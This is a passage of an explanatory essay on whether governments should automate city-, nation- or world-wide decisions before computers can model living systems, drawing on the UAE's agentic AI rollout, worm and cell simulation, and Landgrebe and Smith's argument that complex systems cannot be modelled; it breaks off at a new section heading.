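# Whether global decisions should be automated before computers can model complex living systems

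## What automating a global decision means, and what an adequate model is

A global decision is one that binds a whole city, economy, nation or the world. Examples include budgets, fishing quotas, pricing rules and land-use plans. Governments have used computers to help with such decisions for more than half a century. In the early 1970s, for instance, Chile's Project Cybersyn connected state-owned factories to a computer in Santiago. A newer question is whether computers should make these decisions themselves, and how much they would first have to get right about the people and places involved.

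Part of the dispute is about biology. Because societies consist of living things, some people hold that a computer that cannot yet predict what a worm will do should not direct a nation. Others think this is the wrong standard, or that no standard would be high enough. People who seem to disagree are sometimes picturing different machines, because "automation" and "model" each have several meanings.

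### Four degrees of automation

Suppose a city's reservoir runs low in a dry summer, and each day the water department has to decide whether to ban garden watering across the city. A computer receives readings from the reservoir, the pumps and the household meters, and forecasts demand. The department can give the computer one of four levels of involvement in the decision.

At the lowest degree of automation, called decision support, a computer system advises and a person decides. For example, the forecast shows the reservoir falling below its safe level in nine days, the computer recommends a ban, and the head of the department decides. Cities already use decision support for water. *The status quo*, Jieutsa's University of Montreal study of municipalities in Quebec, describes CANN Forecast, a tool that learns from past consumption to predict demand for drinking water and to rank where the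 city should step in first.

At the next degree of automation, the computer drafts the ban, writes the notice to residents and prepares the new settings for the network, but acts only after an official approves. The official still decides each case, although approving a finished proposal takes less thought than answering an open question.

Under action subject to veto, the computer announces at noon that the ban will start at six, and it starts unless the duty engineer stops it. The equipment may be the same as before, but the result is different when the engineer does nothing. If the engineer is busy with a burst main, the ban goes ahead, whereas it would have been held up if it needed approval.

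At the highest degree of automation, people choose the goal and build the system but take no part in the particular decision. The ban comes into force, devices at the meters enforce it, the computer lifts it when the reservoir recovers, and officials read about it in a log. Any check on the decision therefore has to come from somewhere else. *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a supervisory layer for municipal AI that adapts the law's "reasonable person", the imaginary careful citizen against whom courts measure conduct.

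An automated decision is one that a computer system makes and carries out without a person approving each case. By that definition, the veto arrangement is automation and the approval arrangement is not. The distinction is less firm in practice. An official who receives three hundred proposals a day and accepts each within seconds has formally approved them all, but switching to a veto would probably change little for the city.

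The degree of automation is also separate from the reach of the decision. A pump that switches itself on when pressure drops is fully automatic and uncontroversial. A watering ban binds everyone in the city, however it is decided. The argument is over highly automated decisions with wide reach.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that within two years half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the Dubai Media Office's official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the rollout will be phased, with continuous assessment of performance and impact. But the government will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new system,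 which gives them a reason to hurry.

Agentic AI systems pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of government officials describes the human role as setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step, which corresponds to the two upper degrees of automation. The group also thinks the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for keeping it safe.

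Most of what the UAE has launched so far operates at a lower level. According to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, ministers approved a first list of services to convert on 18 May, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. The government launched its first four agents the same month, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent supports procurement teams, and the customer-service agent gives human staff faster access to information.

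In August the project expanded into policy, with a workshop for more than 100 officials on using agents in policy-making, foresight and the structure of government, under the principle "human leads, AI enables" (Middle East AI News, *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*, 2026). On 2 September the Cabinet approved an AI adviser for itself, made up of 32 assistants. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reported that the assistants analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely impact, make recommendations and follow up on how ministries carry out decisions.

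The Cabinet adopted a full strategy on 25 November. Its targets include cutting the time for government operations by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent (Gulf News, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run their agents, and reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant that from March 2027 will handle requests from anyone using government services. Two days later, Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 technology partners had joined the platform. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each chose a goal of 75 per cent, which is higher than the national target, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

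These launches, approvals and training programmes show progress, but they are much weaker evidence about results, such as how many operations agents now run or how often they make mistakes. The target is also unclear. In April the prime minister spoke of autonomous decision-making, while the wording in the November strategy is "models supported by Agentic AI". The change may be a retreat or just loose drafting. Either way, "half of operations" does not specify a degree of automation, so an office where an agent drafts letters could count the same as one where an agent sets tax penalties.

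### Routine services and policy decisions

Renewing a licence is a routine service. The law already sets the conditions, thousands of similar cases arrive every month, and anyone wrongly refused can complain. Deciding what the conditions should be is policy. Governments do it rarely, the effects may take years to appear, and people disagree about what would count as a good result.

One task can involve both kinds of work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), an article on guidance that two United Nations agencies issued in November, gives the example of software that recommends which roads a city should repair first. Processing the inspection data helps the city find the damaged surfaces. Dividing a limited repair budget between neighbourhoods also involves public priorities, so officials have to be able to assess the recommendation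 and explain their choice. One of the two agencies, the International Telecommunication Union, has also published *Autonomous cities and AI* (2026), a guide for cities that increasingly manage their services with minimal human intervention. The two publications are compatible only if somebody separates the data work from the setting of priorities.

In the UAE the separation has held so far, at least on paper. The Cabinet's adviser recommends and ministers decide, while the promises of autonomy mostly concern services. A cautious government would choose that order. But a routine service can become a global decision without anyone proposing one. For example, a tax-audit agent handles one company at a time, but if it selects companies from the whole country by a single rule, that rule binds the economy as a law would, without having been debated in any parliament.

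City officials may also slide from one degree of automation to the next without deciding to. For *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?*, Jieutsa (2026) interviewed eleven city managers in Quebec about scenarios in which municipal AI moves from assisting decisions to making them. He traces a drift toward what he calls "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise algorithmic infrastructure instead of running it. In the water department, for example, approving the computer's ban could become a formality after three summers of good advice, and after a few more the department might no longer employ anyone who could work out whether a ban is needed without the computer.

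Eleven managers in one province are a small sample, and their answers to scenarios are evidence only of what they expect or would accept. *The status quo* gives better evidence of what the machines already do. Jieutsa reviewed 77 documents from 2020 to 2025 and interviewed 13 municipal officials, six of them elected. He found cameras on city vehicles that detect potholes, software that adjusts traffic lights to the flow of cars, chatbots, and models that estimate how a construction site will affect traffic. Some of these act by themselves, but only on narrow matters. More broadly, he found that such tools become part of administrative routine and shape certain decisions in advance, although no politician campaigned for this. The two studies agree, but they share an author and a province, so neither independently confirms the other.

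### Models, living systems and feedback

A model is a simplified representation of a system that people use to predict or explain its behavior. The water department's forecasting model is an equation that predicts demand from the weather and the day of the week. It leaves out almost everything else about the city, which is not a fault in itself, because a model that tracked every tap would be slower and perhaps no more accurate.

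Simplifying is riskier when the system is complex, meaning that it has many interacting parts and its overall behaviour is hard to infer from them. In road traffic, for example, a person can know exactly how each driver brakes and still be unable to predict where a jam will form.

The parts of a living system also maintain and change one another. In a cell, enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together. Pumps in a waterworks don't repair each other or grow new pumps. Cells, organisms and ecosystems are living systems in the plain sense, and biologists have tried to simulate several of them, from bacteria to worms and flies. The term can also be applied to societies. Residents elect the council that sets the watering rules, and if the rules are strict enough, they dig wells, replace their lawns or vote the council out, so next summer's city differs from the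 one the department modelled. The comparison has limits, since people, unlike enzymes, have opinions about the purpose of the system they belong to.

Feedback is the use of measured results to correct the next action. A standard small example is the float in a cistern, which opens a valve when the water sinks and closes it when the water rises. It works without predicting anyone's behaviour. A city can manage its reservoir in much the same way, by checking the level every morning and tightening or relaxing the rules on water use. This works if results come back soon enough to act on. The effect of a watering ban can be seen in the meter readings the next day, but it may take twenty years to find out whether a land-use plan was a mistake.

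### Three tests of an adequate model

A model is adequate if it is good enough for the decision at hand. The same forecast may be adequate for scheduling pumps but useless for setting water prices. Three tests help to judge adequacy: the model should reproduce the system's past behaviour, it should predict the effects of new interventions (deliberate changes to the system), and its parts should correspond to real parts of the system.

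A model can pass the first test perfectly and fail the second. Suppose a city's households use 100 million litres of water a day, plus another 30 million for gardens in hot weeks. When the city asks residents to save water, a third of the garden watering stops, which saves 10 million litres a day. For years the city has made this appeal in every hot week and never in a cool one. Its records therefore contain only cool weeks without an appeal, at 100 million litres a day, and hot weeks with one, at 120 million.

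An analyst who has the consumption figures and the dates of the appeals fits a simple equation. Let A be 1 in a week with an appeal and 0 otherwise:

use = 100 + 20A

The equation matches every week on record and will keep predicting correctly as long as the city keeps its habit. Now the city lets a computer use the equation to reduce consumption. According to the equation, each appeal adds 20 million litres a day, so the computer stops the appeals and predicts use of 100 million litres a day in the next hot week. Actual use is 130 million. If the treatment works can supply only 125 million, some taps run dry.

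More data of the same kind would not have helped, and neither would adding the weather. Let H be 1 in a hot week and 0 in a cool one, and try

use = 100 + aH + bA

In the records, H and A are always equal, so every pair of values with a + b = 20 fits equally well. Appeals could add 20 million litres, do nothing, or save 10 million, and the records would be the same. The city can distinguish these possibilities by intervening. If it deliberately skips the appeal in one hot week and measures 130 million litres, a must be 30 and b must be −10.

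The corrected equation gets that intervention right, but it still doesn't represent gardens. Suppose a water main bursts in a cool week and the city issues an appeal. The equation predicts that use will fall to 90, but nobody is watering a garden, so it stays at 100. A model that represents households and gardens separately, and in which appeals affect only the gardens, gets all four situations right.

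| Situation | Actual use | Appeals only | Weather and appeals | Households and gardens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool week, no appeal (on record) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hot week, appeal (on record) | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Hot week, no appeal (new) | 130 | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Cool week, appeal (new) | 100 | 120 | 90 | 100 |

This is the reason for the third test. Nobody can try every intervention beforehand, and a model whose parts correspond to those of the real system is more likely to predict the effects of untried ones correctly. It may still be wrong, because the modeller may have picked the wrong parts or left out one that matters.

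A city can easily run the second test on its water model by skipping one appeal and reading the meters. Running the test on a model of a nation's budget is expensive and slow, and there is no copy of the nation to compare with. How much that matters depends on whether a government needs a model that passes all three tests before it automates a decision.

### Four positions

Under the simpler-systems-first proposal, computers should successfully model simple living things, and then more complex ones, before they direct societies. A more pessimistic view is that nobody will ever model living systems well enough, so waiting for an adequate model of a society means waiting forever. Central direction means that one authority or computer system sets the actions of many people or organisations. Its opponents argue that it fails however good the model is, because the knowledge it needs is scattered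 and people disagree about the goals. Others answer that incomplete models are enough, as long as someone measures the results and corrects the errors in time.

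## The case for understanding simpler living systems first

No single text sets out the case for waiting. Its parts come from robotics, systems engineering, biology and writing about cities, and most of the people who supplied them were arguing about something else. Assembled, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies are living systems, or depend on living systems.
2. Directing a system safely requires an adequate model of it.
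3. Computers do not yet have an adequate model of even a simple organism.
4. An automated system can make the same error everywhere at once, and some of those errors may be irreversible.
5. Therefore governments should wait before they automate global decisions.

### Who holds the premises

The claim about societies has a strong and a weak form. In *What computers must do*, Mehaffy (2024) comes close to the strong form. He argues that robust cultures, like ant colonies and immune systems, regulate themselves through dense networks of feedback, and he likens a global economy that uses up its resources without replacing them to a cancer. The weak form does not depend on comparing societies to living systems, since a fishing quota fails if the fish stop breeding. Mehaffy wants economies and technologies to have more of the feedback that living systems have, and people to stay involved at every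 stage, but he does not ask governments to wait for better models.

*The Coming Dark Age* (Vacca, 1971) is about power grids, telephone networks and other large technical systems. Vacca wrote that engineers should model such a system mathematically before building or rebuilding it, so that they can predict its behaviour without running it. Because the model is only approximate, they then have to compare its predictions with experiments to find out how far they can rely on it.

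Few large systems started this way. Many grew piece by piece as demand rose, with no long-term plan. In notes added in 2000, Vacca described them as still spreading "without an overall global design", through the uncoordinated decisions of many organisations, so that nobody could gather adequate knowledge of their structure. Someone modelling a country's communications or economy has no design drawings to start from, as someone modelling a bridge would.

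One of his cases shows how a forecast goes wrong in these conditions. In 1967 the New York Telephone Company expected economic growth to level off, concluded that demand for its service would rise by no more than 4 per cent the next year, and cut its construction budget by $24 million. Demand soared instead, as trading on Wall Street picked up, computers sent more data over telephone lines, and welfare agencies began to pay their clients' phone bills. Vacca thought that crime, which a forecast based on national income left out, also added to the load. People stayed at home and talked, and when they went out they left the receiver off the hook so that a burglar who rang first would think someone was in.

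Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed in *The relationship between matter and life* (2001) that programs could predict the behaviour of fluids, planets and nuclear explosions, but "we are not good at modelling living systems, at small or large scales". He considered four explanations. Modellers might have a few parameters wrong, their models might fall below some threshold of complexity, their computers might be too slow, or they might be missing something nobody had yet imagined. He doubted that wrong parameters were to blame, since someone would have stumbled on the right ones by then, and he gave most of his space to the missing idea.

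To show what a missing idea would look like, Brooks imagined programmers who simulate elastic objects but leave out mass because they don't quite understand physics. The objects fall correctly, so the programmers notice nothing wrong until two objects collide. The city's equation for water use failed in the same way. What biologists lack could be mathematics rather than a new substance or force. Brooks (2002), in *Beyond Computation*, compared biologists with astronomers before calculus, who could describe the motions of the planets but lacked the mathematics for a really good predictive model.

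Some of his examples no longer hold. He suggested that computer vision might need an undiscovered principle before programs could recognise objects and read facial expressions. Programs now do both, largely because of bigger neural networks, more data and more computing power, which favours the explanations he thought less interesting. Vacca was also wrong about chess. In 1971 he was sure that the best player would be human for several decades, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Predictions that computers will never do something because they cannot do it yet have a poor record.

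Still, a program that recognises faces is not a model of how animals see just because it can do the task, since its parts need not correspond to anything in an eye or a brain. Brooks may yet be right about models of living things. Models of cells and worms are still partial, and he repeated his doubt in *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor* (Brooks, 2019). When a colleague there pressed him for the next step, he conceded that he had not given an answer, then guessed that it might be a mathematics of how small pockets of order combine into larger ones.

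Vacca described how errors can spread between large systems. When one has trouble, people turn to another and add to its load. Someone who can't get through by telephone drives instead, for example, and the extra cars worsen the traffic jam that holds up the repair crew. He feared that a few stoppages that happened to coincide in the same area could paralyse an advanced country and kill millions of people.

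Vacca had expected the new dark age to begin before 2000, but it did not. In 2000 he admitted his mistake, adding of his chapter on telephones, "Mostly I got it wrong." Programming errors did block telephones on the American East Coast for many hours and disturb air traffic control, but service came back. His evidence is therefore good for showing that errors spread, but weak for showing that their effects are permanent. Biology has better examples of permanent effects, since extinction cannot be reversed.

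### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends mainly on the claim that directing a society safely requires an adequate model of it. If a government could keep a society on course just by measuring and correcting, which engineers and biologists dispute, then the failure to simulate a worm would matter only to biologists. The argument depends less on its other premises. For example, a person can deny that a city is alive and still worry about its power supply, as Vacca did.

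If computers shouldn't set budgets because they lack an adequate model of society, it seems that finance ministers shouldn't either, since they also lack one.

Supporters of waiting can answer that people's errors are more varied. A hundred mayors make different mistakes, so residents can see which city is doing badly and copy another. They lose that comparison when one program runs every city and repeats the same mistake in all of them. This is a good argument against any uniform decision, including one that a national ministry makes by hand, but it is much weaker against automation in which a hundred cities use different programs and monitor each other.

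Despite his own warnings, Vacca still accepted computers in control rooms. From 1971 to 1974 he directed the design and construction of a computerised system that detected accidents on the toll motorway through Naples and limited how many vehicles could enter at each ramp. He criticised the habit of buying a computer instead of analysing the problem. He also thought some slogans of the time were meaningless, or true only in special cases, including "Any large systemic problem can be defined by a mathematical model." He would have only partly agreed with anyone who expected a good enough model to settle the matter.

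### From the cell to the city

Under the simpler-systems-first proposal, researchers would model a cell, then a small animal, then an ecosystem, and only then a city. The idea of turning to simpler systems first is about as old as the electronic computer. In a letter of November 1946, quoted in Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, the mathematician John von Neumann complained to his colleague Norbert Wiener that brain research was like studying ENIAC, a room-sized computer, with no instrument smaller than about two feet and no tool for intervening more delicate than a fire hose. He wanted to set the brain aside for the time being and understand viruses completely.

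Biologists made similar plans. In 1963 Sydney Brenner proposed to study the "simplest possible differentiated organism", meaning one with several kinds of cell. According to *Of Worms and Programmes* (de Chadarevian, 1998), he wanted an animal with a short life cycle that laboratories could easily breed in large numbers, and with few enough cells to study exhaustively. He chose a small worm. Francis Crick proposed an even simpler organism in *Project K* (1973), which called for "the complete solution" of the bacterium *E. coli*, with a central laboratory to supply everyone with mutants and materials.

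Crick and the biophysicist Harold Morowitz disagreed on what makes an organism simple. Crick ruled out the mycoplasmas, which are smaller than *E. coli*, because they were hard to handle and needed a complicated growth medium. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Successfully Model a Living Cell with Software*, Morowitz recommended starting with them in 1984 because they were the simplest bacteria anyone had managed to culture. A digest in eLife argues for going further and modelling synthetic "minimal" bacteria, which have fewer genes than almost any other living thing.

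Others doubt that a cell is the right place to begin. OpenWorm's volunteers, who are trying to simulate Brenner's worm, argue in *Project Background* that a single cell that doesn't move, such as yeast, is too little to build on, and that if researchers fail with the worm, they will never manage a human brain. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* also starts with the worm, then moves on to the larval zebrafish, the mouse and perhaps the human. Both plans lead to a brain. The ecosystem and the city are additions to this sequence, and the biologists' experience offers little guidance on how to reach them.

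There are still strong reasons to start with simple systems, which are easier to measure fully. Brenner's worm has 302 neurons, which allows 302 × 301, or 90,902, possible one-way connections. Anatomists traced the real ones with electron microscopes decades ago. A city of a million people has about a trillion possible one-way connections between people, and the real ones change every day.

Researchers can also repeat experiments more easily on simple systems. Suppose an intervention shifts some behaviour by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. By the usual rule of thumb, an experimenter needs about 16/0.5², or 64, subjects in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A laboratory can raise 128 worms in a few days. Because nearly every worm has the same neurons in the same places, laboratories can also pool their measurements neuron by neuron. Researchers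 cannot make 128 copies of a country, and the streets of one city have no exact counterparts in another.

Failure is cheap, too. If the model of a worm is wrong, a few worms die or a paper goes unpublished.

Danny Hillis, who designed an early parallel computer called the Connection Machine, argued in a 1993 essay republished by the Long Now Foundation that simplified computer models can also give scientists ideas about things too complicated to predict. He complained that physicists used models this way, but biologists valued them only for predicting data. Experiments inside a computer are exactly repeatable, cost little and run fast. A simulation of evolution can pass through hundreds of thousands of generations in a few hours, and researchers can inspect every gene.

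He gave examples of ideas that came from such models. A simulation of mosquitoes in Orange County, California, suggested that killing larvae hardly affects the number of adults, and researchers were planning a large field experiment to test this. Models of how flies detect motion suggested that neurons with a particular function must exist, and experimenters later found them.

But Hillis thought that simple models can only suggest what might be true, and that only an experiment on the real system can establish it. He applied this to living models as well as computer models, since a worm's nervous system proves nothing about a mammal's. Read strictly, his essay supports studying worms before cities, but it weakens the case that success with worms would qualify anyone to run a city.

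### Worms and cities

Hillis also explained why biologists trust a worm more than a program. All known life shares ancestors, so a worm and a cat may have much in common that nobody has yet observed. Computer models, he wrote, are "only similar by construction; life is similar by descent". A city is not similar to a worm by descent, even though its residents are distantly related to the worm. The worm's cells also share one set of genes, evolved to serve one body and die together, while a city's residents compete, move away and disagree about its purpose.

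Supporters of the proposal can accept all this and still use the worm to test methods. If a team has an animal's complete wiring diagram and can repeat experiments as often as it likes, but still can't predict what the animal will do, it has little reason to trust the same methods in a city, where it has neither advantage.

Large systems are not always harder to predict than their parts, so the case for understanding simpler systems first is not decisive. An insurer cannot tell which of its customers will die this year but knows roughly how many will. Cities forecast water demand without modelling their residents' brains. The Conversation's *Life boils down to five rules or so, says the Madingley Model* describes a simulation of ecosystems across the whole globe, which scientists at Microsoft Research built from a single set of biological rules without first simulating a worm. Five processes,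 together with an organism's body mass at birth and at maturity, define its role.

However, regularities like these tend to hold while people and animals keep their habits, and governments often make global decisions to change habits. Life tables, for example, are little help in predicting deaths from a new disease. The failure to model worms is therefore weak evidence against automating a forecast of next week's water demand, but better evidence against letting a computer try out a policy that no city has tried. The computer would have to know how the parts of the system react to the policy, and modellers of organisms have struggled with parts that react.

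### People who read the forecast

A worm doesn't change its behaviour because someone has published a prediction about it. People do. Suppose 6,000 drivers would cross a city's bridge tomorrow morning if nobody issued a forecast, and the bridge can comfortably carry 4,000. The city publishes a forecast of F cars. For every two cars by which F exceeds 4,000, one driver stays away, so that

traffic = 6,000 − ½(F − 4,000) = 8,000 − ½F

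If the city used a model that was perfectly accurate as long as nobody read its forecasts, it would publish a forecast of 6,000 cars, and 5,000 would come. The city can do better by looking for a forecast that comes true after drivers have read it. If F is the published forecast, solving F = 8,000 − ½F gives about 5,333 cars.

So prediction is possible even when people read the forecasts, but the city has to know how strongly drivers react, and it can't learn this by studying cells. The reaction can also change. Suppose drivers come to trust the forecast and react three times as strongly, in both directions, so that a low forecast attracts them. Traffic is now 12,000 − 1½F. If the city publishes 6,000 on the first day and the previous day's count on each day after that, traffic on the first three days is 3,000, 7,500 and 750.

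The history of the subject partly supports the proposal. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow saw the same growing swings in machines for tracking aircraft, which over-corrected until they lost the target. Lamm recounts that they asked a physiologist whether people ever did this, and learned of patients whose hands swing more and more widely as they reach for something. The same principle applied to machines and bodies, and it applies to the bridge too, but each new system needed its own measurements.

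Simple animals may also be more useful for studying reaction than they seem. Brooks was fascinated by polyclad flatworms, which have about 2,000 neurons. If an experimenter replaces a flatworm's brain with another one, inserted backwards, the animal walks backwards for a few days and then recovers. Some behaviours return sooner than others, and after certain operations some never return. A model that predicted which behaviours would return, and when, would be forecasting how a living system reorganises itself after someone interferes with it, which also matters for societies. It would still not cover drivers who try to guess what other drivers will do. Game theory, which von Neumann helped to found, deals with such guessing, but Vacca thought it useful only in simple, well-defined cases with enough information.

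### Who would decide that the models are good enough

Crick would call the solution of the bacterium "complete" when it appeared that further experiments could easily explain whatever remained using established facts and ideas. He did not expect anyone to work out every protein. His definition is a sensible goal for a laboratory but an unworkable condition for automating a national budget, because it depends on a judgment about what is left to explain, and experts with different hopes will judge that differently.

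The history of worm simulation shows how both the deadline and the standard for success can keep shifting. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* traces OpenWorm to the engineer Giovanni Idili, who announced on 1 January 2010 that his new year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, the blogger ccli lists earlier attempts in Oregon, at Sony and in Hiroshima, and jokes that every five years somebody promises the full worm within the next decade. Sceptics can also raise the standard by asking for one more detail each time a model improves.

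Companies that sell automation will want to declare the condition met. So will ministers in places like the United Arab Emirates, where their superiors judge them on how fast they adopt automation. Vacca noticed long ago that people who design and sell large systems like to call them optimised but very rarely demonstrate it. Officials who fear for their jobs, on the other hand, have a reason to keep finding the models inadequate.

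The best remedy is to set the test before anyone knows the results. A panel independent of the modellers could choose 100 interventions that no team has seen, such as silencing a particular neuron. The teams would deposit their predictions before other laboratories ran the experiments. A fair test would require the model to predict a worm's response at least as accurately as the response of another worm given the same treatment. This standard is strict but reachable. If individual worms vary around their average with standard deviation σ, two worms typically differ by about 1.4σ, while a perfect model of the average worm typically misses by σ.

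With some effort, ecologists could run a similar test on ponds. The test would not work for a city, because there is no second copy from which to set a pass mark. Someone would have to decide which errors to measure, such as minutes of delay, litres of water or evictions, and how large they can be. Scientists can measure such errors, but they have no special authority to decide which ones residents should accept. An elected council has a better claim to decide, although it would then be judging a model that few of its members understand.

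Waiting for better models also has drawbacks. Vacca, though alarmed, held that a barely satisfactory system available soon is often preferable to a much better one available much later. A government waiting for an adequate model of its fisheries must still set this year's quota, using whatever model or hunch its officials have.

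## The case that living systems can never be modelled well enough

A government that waits for an adequate model of its fisheries, or of its society, may be waiting for something that cannot exist. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, the founder of a German AI company and a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that mathematics cannot describe living systems well enough for a computer to reproduce what they do. Their main target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that copes with the world at least as well as people do. Slightly rearranged, the argument runs:

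1. To reproduce a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
3. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
4. So nobody can reproduce them in software.
5. The only way to build an AGI is to reproduce them in software.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" strictly. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that the obstacle lies in mathematics rather than in slow computers or missing data. One of their examples is the halting problem: no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics.

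A government deciding whether to automate its budget mainly needs to consider the claim that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system. The claim is relevant because it extends to societies, which the book describes as "complex systems of complex systems".

### Seven features of a complex system

The book lists seven features that make a system hard to model. The philosopher Jonathan Simon, one of its critics, calls a system with all seven "fully complex". He explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) that living systems generally have all of them.

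| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving make-up | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part and interaction appear | A child learns to swim and can now move in new ways |
| Interactions that depend on the element | Different kinds of part play different roles, and the roles can change | In a cell, a kinase moves phosphate from one molecule, ATP, to a protein |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act together | A runner's muscles, powered by chemistry, work against gravity |
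| Non-ergodicity | Averages do not predict the path of a single case | Games in a school playground change at any moment, for any number of reasons |
| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down | An animal eats |
| Context-dependence | The system behaves differently in different surroundings | A housefly becomes erratic behind a window pane |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start become large ones later | Two nearly identical days lead to different weather a month later |

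The planets have almost none of these features. Gravity dominates their motion, and the same variables describe that motion from one century to the next. *Ontologies of common sense, physics and mathematics* (2023) places the solar system very close to what it calls a logic system, one that people can predict with equations and rules. Every machine that works as intended is also a logic system in this sense, including a computer running a neural network with billions of parameters, which is complicated but not complex.

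### Why the mathematics might be missing

The book rules out models that are "synoptic and adequate". By the definitions Simon quotes, a synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or part of it, or to reproduce its behaviour. A model is adequate if it satisfies a stated set of requirements, either because its errors are too small to measure or because they don't matter for the purpose.

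Here too, whether a model is adequate depends on its purpose, but this purpose is extremely demanding because the software would have to deal with whatever comes up in a human life. A model that does not meet this standard might still be able to schedule a city's pumps. Landgrebe and Smith accept that useful partial models exist, for example of some features of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act in the body.

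*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021) gives a compact version of the case. It argues that a mathematical model needs a fixed list of variables, but the list for a complex system keeps changing. For example, a city's water model that covers only households and gardens has no variable for wells if residents start to dig them. A system can also start to follow different principles when its surroundings change. The paper adds that even when harnessed honey bees learn to associate two stimuli, nobody can model the process exactly in a way that holds across laboratories using the same set-up.

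Machine learning removes the need to write the equations by hand, but it relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that a small error on past data does not guarantee a small error on new data if the process that generates the data has changed. The city's equation for water use failed in this way once the city stopped its appeals.

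They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the stake. If everyone starts with 100 dollars, the expected average after 20 rounds is about 265 dollars, while a player with ten wins and ten losses has about 35. Roughly three-quarters of the players have lost money, and a few lucky ones raise the average.

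The gamble shows that an average can mislead, as a rise in mean income can. It doesn't show that non-ergodic systems can't be analysed mathematically, since every player's chances are easy to calculate. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such a simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. Those systems are hard to model because their rules change as they run, and a system can be non-ergodic without its rules changing.

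On their view, faster computers would not help. The physicist David Deutsch conjectured that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They answer that someone would first have to supply the equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with. Even a perfect simulation of one brain would show only one of many possible paths.

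Like Rodney Brooks, Smith blames missing mathematics, but he doesn't expect anyone to find it. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), he said success would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath."

If living systems can never be modelled well enough, waiting for better models is pointless. The simpler-systems-first proposal would set a condition that nobody can meet. Researchers would get stuck near the beginning because, according to the 2021 paper, engineers cannot match the intelligence of even a bee. A government would have to give up automating global decisions permanently, or justify automation on grounds other than an adequate model.

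The two philosophers nevertheless call themselves "fervent optimists" about narrower AI. Landgrebe's company supplies systems for handling insurance claims and medical bills, tasks that don't require a model of a person's life.

### Unpredictable weather and predictable climate

Chaos limits prediction in a well-understood way. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of weather from a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other.

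Better instruments help little when forecast errors grow quickly. If errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, an error of 0.1 degrees today grows to 6.4 degrees in 12 days, which makes the forecast almost worthless. Thermometers ten times as accurate would delay an error of that size by only about a week.

But a system that is unpredictable in detail can have very predictable statistics. A one-line equation is enough to show this:

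next x = 4x(1 − x)

Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.994 and 0.996 after three steps, but to 0.04 and 0.62 after ten. For almost every starting value, in the long run a third of the results fall below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. Someone who cannot predict the hundredth value can still predict these proportions with confidence.

No forecaster can say whether it will rain in Santiago on 12 July ten years from now, but anyone who knows the city can say that July will be wetter than January. An engineer who designs storm drains needs to know how often heavy rain falls, not the dates. Landgrebe and Smith complain that weather forecasts are never accurate over longer periods and that climate models are never accurate at all. Elsewhere, in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they more fairly call a forecast a "partial emulation" of the weather, and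 a partial emulation is enough for many decisions.

Their case is stronger when the rules themselves change. If the 4 in the equation becomes 3.2, the values soon alternate between about 0.51 and 0.80. A forecaster who still relied on the old proportions would expect a third of the results to fall below 0.25, but none would. When the climate warms, the statistics of the weather shift too, but the physics of air and water stays the same, so modellers can use it to estimate the new statistics. Economists have no equally stable laws for predicting how people will respond to a tax that nobody has tried.

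### Impossible, or only unknown

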